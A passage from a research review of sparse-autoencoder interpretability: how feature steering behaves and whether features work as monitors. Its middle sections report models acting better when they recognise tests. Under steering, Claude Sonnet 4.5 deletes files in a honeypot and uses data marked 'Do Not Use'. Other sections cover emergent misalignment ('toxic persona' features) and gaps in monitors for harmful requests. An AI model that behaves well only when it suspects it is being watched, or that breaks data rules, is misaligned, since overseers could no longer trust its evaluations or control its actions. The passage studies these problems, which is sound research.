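Activations can predict an output without affecting it, as the first section explained. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally that a record of activations and outputs on ordinary prompts need not determine the size of an edit's effect, or even its sign, because the edit may change the activation in a direction in which it never varies on those prompts. For instance, if two entries of the activation are always equal on ordinary text, the record cannot show what happens when only one of them changes.

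They then compared two ways of predicting an edit's effect, using SAE features from four models and tasks such as naming capital cities and simple addition. One is a kind of probe, based on observation. It fits a straight line relating the feature's reading at the last word of the prompt to the model's confidence in the right answer, then uses the slope to predict the edit's effect.

The other uses the gradient, a list of how fast the output changes as each entry of the activation increases. Researchers can compute it for one prompt in a single backward pass. In the first section's worked example, ablating the feature changed the activation by (−1.2, −1.6). If the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the predicted change in the output is −1.2 × 0.5 − 1.6 × 0.1 = −0.76.

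Among ablations that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in only 17–35%. The probe reads only the last word, where many of the features are never active, so it often predicts no change. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong, which is why the probe looks worse than guessing. A probe that averages over the whole prompt avoids most of this problem but still overestimates the effects. For steering, the typical effect estimated from the gradient was only 3–5% as large as the one estimated from the probe.

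This matters when someone chooses a feature. Guo and colleagues checked which of a discovery method's candidate features had the largest steering effect. The gradient ranked that feature first in 16 of 28 comparisons, the discovery method's own score in 3, and the probe's slope in 1. In one example, the model was completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the discovery method's top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it only illustrates the problem.

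Gradients are accurate only for fairly small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient was badly wrong for most features. A researcher also has to specify the output of interest beforehand, and the gradient doesn't explain the feature's role. Still, it is a good way to predict how an edit will change one answer, and it requires neither a description nor a circuit.

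### One feature at different strengths

Researchers often check a description by steering at one strength, but a feature can behave differently at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) propose testing each feature over a grid. The grid varies the steering strength, including negative values, and what the researcher steers with, which may be the feature alone, several features together, or a random direction.

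Researchers tested whether a description predicts a feature's effects, using an apparent "AI disclaimer" feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The text that activated it most strongly included answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each feature strength.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
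|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was strengthened or weakened. If the description captured what the feature does, strengthening it should have kept the disclaimers or added more. At +500, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation and introspection, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. The standard check for broken text, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, flagged none of them.

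A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At a steering strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share using a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 90% of the answers avoided heavy repetition, and their vocabulary was as varied as that of unsteered text. The "we" did not simply replace the disclaimer, since 61.1% of the answers contained both.

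Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not know how common such switches are. They screened 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance and rejected the one feature it flagged after inspecting it, but the rule also could not detect the switch in their own disclaimer feature. They had taken the features' top examples from their experiment's answers, not from a large body of text, so a description based on more varied examples might have mentioned contemplation. Even so, a steering test at one strength gives little evidence about what happens at others.

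### The same feature in different contexts

An edit of fixed strength can also affect different prompts differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated individual SAE features in up to 64 contexts each and compared the changes in the scores of all possible next words.

A feature can do the same job in two contexts even if ablating it changes the model's word scores in different directions. Suppose the only possible words are "apple" and "car". If ablating a feature changes their scores by (−2, 0) in one context and (−4, 0) in another, the effects differ in size but have the same direction. If the changes are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), the directions are at right angles. A feature that helps the model copy an earlier word would produce the second pattern if that word was "apple" in one context and "car" in the other.

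Hoang and colleagues call features like this pointer-like, as opposed to value-like features, which are tied to a stored fact, such as which country a city is in. They found pointer-like candidates by looking for features active on at least 90% of the examples in a task, such as copying from a random list of words or applying made-up rules. These features clearly affect the model's performance. In one task, ablating nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

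Hoang and colleagues found that very few pointer-like features had a consistent effect on the word scores. They made 239 selections of these features across four tasks and three SAE designs, counting a feature again if they selected it for another task. Only three selections had effects in a single shared direction, another three had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns they tested for.

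Value-like features were somewhat more orderly. Depending on the SAE design, 14–36% of those with enough data showed some structure in a few directions. But only 25 of the 10,632 such features across the three designs (about 0.2%) had effects in a single shared direction. For example, removing a feature for France might raise the scores of other countries in one sentence and the scores of languages in another.

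These figures come from one layer of one small model and depend on the thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose. Their standard is also stricter than most users of steering need, because two edits can both make a model write about France without changing every word's score in the same proportions. An effect that varies across contexts may still be predictable to someone who knows what the feature does. Given the description "copies the word that came next last time", a researcher could predict which word to expect in each prompt, but they are unlikely to infer this description from the top activating examples, because the copied words have nothing in common.

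### What else changes

Some side effects of suppressing features are hard to guess from any description. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features that seemed to concern philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and a sense of wonder. The model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions stayed intact when any one feature was suppressed at a strength of 500. When they suppressed all three, the model sometimes produced a recipe with the usual headings but meaningless codes in place of the ingredients.

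This failure occurred in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount caused it in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features never caused it in 360 answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model can do without any one of the three features but needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content.

Part of the damage may come from the size of the edit, since suppressing three features at once moves the activation about twice as far as suppressing one. Suppressing a single feature at double strength caused the failure in 1 of 90 answers, too few to settle whether edit size contributes. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features together produced broken text in 20.8% of answers on unrelated tasks, and suppressing one of them equally hard did so in 12.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Edits of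 the same size in random directions produced none. Using feature directions rather than random ones therefore clearly matters in Llama, but suppressing several features at once may add little beyond the effect of a larger edit.

Testing every feature for side effects on every task would take a lot of computation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tried to predict them from statistics that can be calculated without steering. One is how similar a feature's direction is to those of its nearest neighbours. Steering a feature also moves others whose directions overlap with it, so steering one with many close neighbours should disturb more of them. Other statistics describe how the feature's activity is distributed, which features are active at the same time, and how strongly it affects the output words.

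Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how stable each feature's effect was and how many later features the steering disturbed. Stability is how closely the effect on the output in each context matched the feature's average effect, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Forecasts made without the features' descriptions had rank correlations of 0.40–0.59 with stability and 0.38–0.63 with the number of disturbed features, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect ranking. On average, these forecasts were clearly better than forecasts based on how often a feature is active.

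Duan then tested whether the forecasts could help someone choose features. For each model, he picked 25 to 32 features he predicted would steer cleanly and the same number he predicted would not, and steered them all on new text. The last two columns give the number of disturbed features per unit of effect on the output.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Disturbance, predicted clean | Disturbance, predicted messy |
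|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The forecasts worked on both measures only in GPT-2 small, where the evidence for less disturbance was weaker than the evidence for better stability. In Pythia, the predicted-clean features were more stable, but the difference in disturbance could be due to chance. In Llama, they caused about a quarter less disturbance but were not reliably more stable. The result was weakest in Gemma, where they caused 4% less disturbance, which may partly reflect a difference in effect strength. They were also slightly less stable there, though that could be chance. In both Gemma and Llama, even the predicted-clean features had low stability, so their effects varied a great deal between contexts,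 much as Hoang and colleagues found.

The most useful statistic also varied by model. The closeness of neighbouring directions worked best in GPT-2 small, while the effect on output words best predicted disturbance in Llama. Someone with a new model would therefore have to steer a few hundred of its features and measure the results before forecasting the rest, and would still need to test any feature they planned to rely on.

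## Do interventions on partly understood features do what was intended?

Someone who steers a model usually wants to change one property, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. If the model's behaviour then changes, the edit may have changed that property or disturbed something else. This problem is especially clear in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the DeepMind team's favourite example of useful work with incomplete understanding.

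### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios in which an AI agent has a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But more than 80% of the time, it also wrote that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it had noticed the test, its score would be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Discarding the runs in which it mentioned a test would not fix this, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

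The researchers looked for this awareness inside the model by comparing the final version with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained an SAE on the middle layer and checked which features had become more active on the tests. Several of the ten features with the largest increases were for fake or fictional content. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing can't explain the increase.

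The researchers then chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness or contribute to it. Ten were SAE features. Four of these had grown during training, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for instance by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. One was labelled "living in a simulation or dream" and another "lessons or tests from fate or God". The remaining four directions came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, the researchers recorded the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

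Subtracting any one of the 14 directions, at every position in the text, made the model talk about testing much less often. The effect on its behaviour was less consistent. The most effective direction raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%, while most of the others raised it to 1–5% or left it at zero.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says steering revealed that Sonnet 4.5 showed misalignment "at a rate of roughly 8%". This matches the system card, but it is the highest of 14 results, not an estimate of how the model behaves when it is unaware of a test. Eight failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15% on similar prompts, and picking the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. Nanda and colleagues also write that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test, but Anthropic found no evidence that it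 wanted to fool anyone and suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles.

The effect was weaker on two other sets of tests.

| Test set | Mentioned testing, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | from 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
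| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On research sabotage, Sonnet 4.5 with steering misbehaved in one or a few runs out of 50, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of runs. If the steering removed most of Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, that awareness explains little of its improvement over Sonnet 4 on this test. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, which sometimes pushed its misbehaviour on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's rate. This suggests that later training improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

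In the tests on financial crimes, some directions reduced the model's mentions of being tested without causing any misbehaviour. Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model really is fairly well aligned. It could also mean that those directions stopped the model from mentioning a test without stopping it from recognising one. Anthropic suggests that some of its directions may relate mainly to mentioning tests and others to recognising them. Without knowing which directions do which, we can't tell whether unchanged behaviour is evidence of alignment.

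### Lost awareness or side effects?

Steering strongly enough in any direction can make a model behave strangely, so the researchers also steered with ten random SAE features. These reduced talk of testing less than the chosen directions did and caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered. But the researchers matched the random features in size only to the other SAE features. They scaled the directions from prompt pairs differently, and those directions varied in size. According to Nanda and colleagues, the best direction came from a single prompt pair, so the strongest result has no control of matching size.

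In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 learns that it has been sharing a company's secrets with students and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Unsteered, it refused emphatically and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the direction for "undergoing testing", the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic thinks the steering may have led the model to take every available action without considering the ethics, or may just have made it worse at reasoning.

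In a longer audit, a second AI model invented the scenarios and played the other parts. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a classifier and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". Without steering, it left the data out. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it wrote that using the data would violate the policy, then used it anyway. Damaged reasoning is a less likely explanation here, since the model evidently understood the rule. But the result doesn't show that it broke the rule because it no longer suspected a test.

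The edit might also have weakened the model's ethical restraint directly. Suppose awareness of testing lies along (1, 0), ethical restraint lies along (0, 1), and the researchers' direction is an even mixture, (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting twice this direction from an activation of (3, 2) gives (2, 1), so both properties fall by 1. The model would talk less about testing and misbehave more, even if awareness had no influence on its behaviour. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features' top examples don't seem to concern ethics. The second reason is weak because a feature's examples often fail to predict what the feature does.

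The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest observable effects without obvious damage, and excluded garbled transcripts. If those effects included misbehaviour, this comes close to choosing a steering vector for its ability to make a model misbehave, which Lindsey has since warned against.

One way to check for side effects would be to steer the model in situations where it already has little awareness of being tested. Removing that awareness should change its behaviour little. If misbehaviour rose as much as it does in tests, the steering would have to be having some effect other than removing that awareness.

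Anthropic also tested whether the features' activity predicted misalignment without steering. It took 1,000 responses that the earlier snapshot gave to the honeypots and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the four features that had grown during training was slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were misaligned. The features may therefore play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation.

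The audit was useful even without a known circuit, because it showed Anthropic that it could not take the zero on its honeypots at face value. But Anthropic could not work out a corrected figure, because that would require knowing that the steering removed awareness of testing and nothing else that matters. Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism and suggests that circuit-finding methods might help.

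### Evaluation awareness in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, but Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, ran a similar one on open models. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as a prompt telling the model it is talking to a real user paired with one telling it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. GPT-5.4 then rated from 0 to 3 how much each response showed awareness of being tested.

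Steering four models towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the rating, which had little room to fall because at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered responses were already rated 0. At high strengths, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing.

The same direction barely predicted which prompts would lead an unsteered model to mention a test. The rank correlation between the direction's reading and the rating was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in most models it was no better than for a random direction. Steering with a direction can therefore make a model talk about testing even if the direction doesn't explain why the model ordinarily does so. Heidari and colleagues measured only what the models said about testing, so their results do not show whether steering changes how well a model behaves.

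They also followed two Olmo models through successive stages of training. After the first stage of post-training, the direction barely changed (its cosine similarity between any two stages was at least 0.998). Yet steering had larger effects at each stage, concentrated in fewer layers. The most likely explanation is that the rest of the network came to respond differently to the direction. A developer who chose a layer and a strength for one version would need to test them again on the next, even if the feature looked the same.

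### Persona features

Emergent misalignment is easier to work with, because researchers can use another model to detect the bad behaviour and can compare a model before and after the training that caused it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by training GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They then looked for features that could increase or reduce the misalignment.

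From an SAE with 2.1 million features, the researchers kept the 1,000 whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most after the bad training. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of its answers were incoherent, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening any of these ten made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them suppressed misalignment in the badly trained versions.

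The researchers interpreted the ten features only after selecting them by their measured effects, so the steering did not depend on the interpretation. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that have the model play a character. They propose, plausibly, that a model learns many such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it.

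The researchers lacked an account of how the features interact with one another and with the rest of the model, which they say may require work on circuits. They could still control misalignment in general, but were less able to predict what kind of misbehaviour to expect. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more advice to break the law but no more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No misaligned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

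Repairing the model did not require the features. The researchers trained the version that had learned from insecure code for another 35 steps on secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The researchers value the SAE mainly for finding the cause of the misalignment, which they say it did faster than simpler ways of searching the activations.

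In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of study on four open models, with a useful change in the order of the steps. Before steering, they took the features whose activity had shifted most and chose about 30 per model whose descriptions involved subjects such as jailbreaks, manipulation and mockery. For three of the models, they also report results for 50 features picked at random from the same pool. The last two columns give the average of the features' highest misalignment rates.

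| Model | Features chosen | Features that caused misalignment | Rate for the strongest feature | Average, chosen features | Average, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 3.28% | 0.20% |

About one in five of the chosen features caused misalignment, and random features almost never did. This is some of the best evidence that descriptions help people choose which features to steer with. The researchers tried extra steering strengths on the promising chosen features, which gave the chosen group a small advantage, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Still, someone who relied on a description without testing the feature would usually have been wrong. How much a feature's activity had risen after the bad training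 did not predict its effect.

Vetter and colleagues then tried to repair the misaligned models by subtracting features. This worked very well for some features, including one that had made Gemma 2 talk like a megalomaniac, where subtraction reduced misalignment to about 1%. But subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently remove it. The researchers suggest that subtraction works best when the misaligned model relies on the feature. Here, missing knowledge did cause a failure, because steering the original model had shown that a feature could produce the behaviour, but not that it was producing it in the misaligned model.

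Researchers could discover this by subtracting the feature and measuring the result, which is much less work than tracing a circuit. The same approach found fixes that few people would have guessed from the features' descriptions. After Gemma 2 had learned to give bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for "polite uncertainty markers" reduced the model's misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%.

These rates come from an AI judge's scores of 240 answers to eight open-ended questions. Other researchers have criticised this test as unrealistic and sensitive to its thresholds. Misaligned answers also aren't always sincere. When the strongest feature in Gemma 3 was amplified, the model called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, but sometimes added that its suggestions were hypothetical.

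### Editing during training

The persona studies edit a model after it has learned the bad behaviour. Casademunt and Juang's concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) instead ablates the directions for unwanted concepts during training.

Ablating features during training can fail if a developer misses one of the relevant directions, and the results from Gemma 2 make that a realistic worry. Its three strongest features produced different kinds of misalignment in answer to the same question: a wish for everyone to worship the speaker, strict rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. If a developer ablated only one of them, training might still strengthen the others. Knowing which features matter would help prevent this, and that may not require knowing the circuits behind them.

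Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits that researchers find without an SAE. Vetter and colleagues list this work among several studies suggesting that different kinds of bad training lead to similar directions for misalignment. If so, a direction found in a model trained on bad medical advice may also work on one trained on bad legal advice. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that their ten features did work on several misaligned models. Vetter and colleagues mostly found the same, although models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair.

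### Known and unknown names

The features for familiar and unfamiliar names, another of the DeepMind team's examples, are easier to evaluate because the researchers could check the model's answers against a list of facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

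They then looked for SAE features that were active on one group but not the other. A feature active on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.8 for players. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of name, so a feature that worked only for players would rank low. The best features worked for all four kinds.

The SAEs came from the base model, but the researchers steered the chat model, which Google had trained to decline questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, made it decline almost all of them. Strengthening the "known" feature only slightly reduced how often it declined, though the model sometimes invented an answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

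The two features therefore look like opposites but differ greatly in influence. Another experiment supports this. The researchers changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction, and it declined far less often. Whether the model declines seems to depend mainly on that direction, and nobody could have learned this from the two features' activity.

Ferrando and colleagues also worked out part of the mechanism. Certain attention heads normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model uses them to answer. The "unknown" feature reduces these heads' attention to the name. This would explain why strengthening the feature made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

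It also means that the feature can't fix hallucination on its own, because a model in which it was always strengthened would refuse to answer questions it could have answered. To avoid this, a developer would have to strengthen it only on names the model doesn't know. The study gives little guidance on names the model half knows, because its data excludes them.

### Steering towards a named concept

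In all these cases, researchers searched for features connected with a particular behaviour. *AxBench* (2025) tests more generally whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers. One of its prompts calls for an answer that includes elements related to a concept without copying its definition, even if the answer is not fully coherent.

AxBench reports that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at steering language models. When Arad and colleagues later excluded features that detect a concept without producing it, the SAE scores rose considerably but still reached only about half the score of a plain prompt.

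Missing knowledge clearly caused some of this failure, since people had chosen the features by descriptions that did not mention this difference. But finding the missing fact took only one steered prompt per feature.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies directly that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It applies the same ratings to two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it, using labels from several Stack Exchange forums as the concepts. The result suggests that the ranking of methods may depend on which concepts researchers test and how they choose the features, though one model isn't enough to overturn the general finding.

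In 2024, before this benchmark, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had already found reasons to doubt feature steering when they tried to use it to reduce social bias. Strengthening a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's bias score on a standard test. But they also found off-target effects, where steering a feature changed more than the bias it seemed to concern. They knew what activated their features but could not predict how far the effects of steering would spread.

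Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that Anthropic used steering both to try to make models safer and to check that researchers had labelled features correctly. If steering with a feature labelled "neutrality" makes a model less biased, that supports the label, but it can't also be independent evidence that knowing the label was useful.

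They tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results from 2023 and 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B, with publicly available SAEs. They could extract features and steer with them, as Anthropic had. But the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. They tested a different model from Anthropic's and assumed that similar features would appear in both, so some of this sensitivity may come from the public SAEs. However, Vetter and colleagues also found that the effects of steering depended on the layer. All the features that caused misalignment in their four models came from the middle layers they had concentrated on, and steering at other layers had much weaker effects.

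Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should put less effort into making a model's internals interpretable and more into predicting and controlling its output reliably. That seems right for most of the failures above, because measuring the output directly would have exposed them. The advice is less helpful for Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic had measured the output carefully and still could not tell why it changed.

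## Can a feature be monitored before its mechanism is known?

For monitoring, a feature has to be active when the monitored property is present and inactive when it is absent. It doesn't have to cause anything, whereas steering works only if the feature affects the behaviour. Similarly, a falling barometer reading helps predict a storm but doesn't cause it.

A feature that later layers don't use is useless for steering but could still work perfectly for monitoring. Conversely, when Heidari and colleagues steered models with one direction, the models talked about being tested, but readings of that direction barely predicted when the unsteered models would do so.

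A monitor depends on the feature continuing to accompany the property being monitored, and a developer who doesn't know the mechanism has little basis for predicting when that will stop. It may stop when the model receives a new kind of input or is trained further. The feature may also have missed some instances of the property from the start without anyone noticing.

### Rare events and false alarms

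Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of which are attempts at serious misuse. A monitor catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other requests. That gives 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of the alarms are true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) assumes a company pays $0.42 for half a minute of human review and loses $50 for each error it misses. At those prices, reviewing all 1,090 alarms costs about $460 and prevents $4,500 of losses, so the monitor is worth running even though most of its alarms are false. If each alarm locks a user's account instead, the developer locks out about 11 innocent users for every guilty one.

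A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a language model rereads the 1,090 flagged requests, confirms 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 81 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 89% of the remaining alarms are correct. This calculation assumes the two checks make mistakes independently, which may not hold if the same unusual wording causes errors in both.

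Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare the property is, so a high one can be misleading. At an AUC of 0.999, on average one in a thousand harmless requests scores higher than a bad one, which is about 1,000 in every million harmless requests.

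### The failed prediction about new data

In 2025, many interpretability researchers expected SAEs to make better monitors than ordinary probes. An ordinary probe can weight every entry of an activation, so it can pick up any accidental pattern in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features is less able to do this. If those features are the model's real concepts, the SAE-based probe should also stay more accurate on inputs that differ from the training examples.

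Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training probes to recognise harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it. Some training examples hid harmful requests behind jailbreaks, while others included harmful text but asked only for a harmless task, such as counting its words. To test the probes on new data, they used different collections of prompts, different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

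The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and just over 0.999 on new data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fit them and worked on fresh examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new data. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

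One reason may be that the SAE discards information that helps a probe mainly on new data. In another experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. Its score was only 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on new data.

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, but it may not be. Even if it is, the SAE may represent those concepts poorly. It may also represent misleading cues just as neatly, and then limiting a probe to a few features would not make it more likely to use the right ones. The researchers say they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE would perform better. If it would not, the experiment counts against the broader idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts.

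The linear probe's success also doesn't show that it is accurate enough to monitor for very rare misuse, because the test was too small. The new data contained 3,850 examples, some of them harmful. Even if all of them had been harmless and the probe had raised no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still have been nearly 0.08%, or almost 800 in a million requests.

### A wider comparison

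Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE-based probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data. They then added SAE-based probes to the options and checked whether results on separate test data improved.

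With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The SAE-based probes made no meaningful difference on average when examples were few or classes were unbalanced, where they might have helped more because a probe has less to learn from. The researchers tested between 2 and 1,024 training examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The SAE-based probes also did no better than logistic regression when the researchers randomly mislabeled up to half of the training examples.

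The researchers also changed the inputs of eight tasks, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression usually performed better on the changed inputs. One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it was not active on the French phrase. The description was accurate but incomplete, and a developer who relied on it would not have known that the feature worked mainly in English.

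Removing features whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task raised scores on the changed inputs by 0.02 in one task and 0.05 in another, far less than the scores had dropped. Most of the drop therefore happened because the relevant features didn't work on those inputs.

Results like these depend on how good the ordinary probes are. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE-based probes slightly beat ordinary ones when they could use every word of a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues at first saw a similar improvement. Their SAE-based probes won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last word and on 19.6% when they used the whole text, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last word. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which words to attend to, the SAE-based probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our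 recent work on SAE probing*, the two lead researchers called the final results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

Ordinary probes are not always robust either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared them with sparse autoencoder features for detecting whether a model recognises that a question is answerable. The probes did better on the kind of data used to train them. On other datasets, the probes' performance varied widely, while the features ranged from almost random to better than the probes. A developer would have to test both on the new data to know which to use.

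These results are evidence against SAE-based monitors, but they give fairly good support for monitoring a feature before its mechanism is known. People trained these linear probes without knowing anything about the circuits behind them, and the probes often worked well enough when someone could label the property.

SAEs also helped DeepMind's team build its ordinary probe. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this difference and others like it before training the probes. Interpretable features were a useful check on the data here, though a simpler method might have worked. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, then showed that they could also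 find it by checking which words an ordinary probe responded to most.

### Features that stay silent

A feature's top activating examples show where it was active, but not where it should have been active and wasn't. All 50 top examples of a feature could be harmful requests, and the feature could still miss half of all harmful requests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures this by showing a language model 15 texts on which a feature was active and asking the model to write 10 more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it is active.

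When the test was applied to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a small Gemma model, most features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. In the example of 100 bad requests, a monitor based on one of those 23 might catch 20 instead of 90, even though its description would look excellent.

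The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature with real examples. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated their feature. Most of the failures were therefore due to the features rather than the quality of the texts. The overall results are probably too favourable, because Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the features they had sampled. They left out features that were too rare and those that stopped responding when they shortened the examples.

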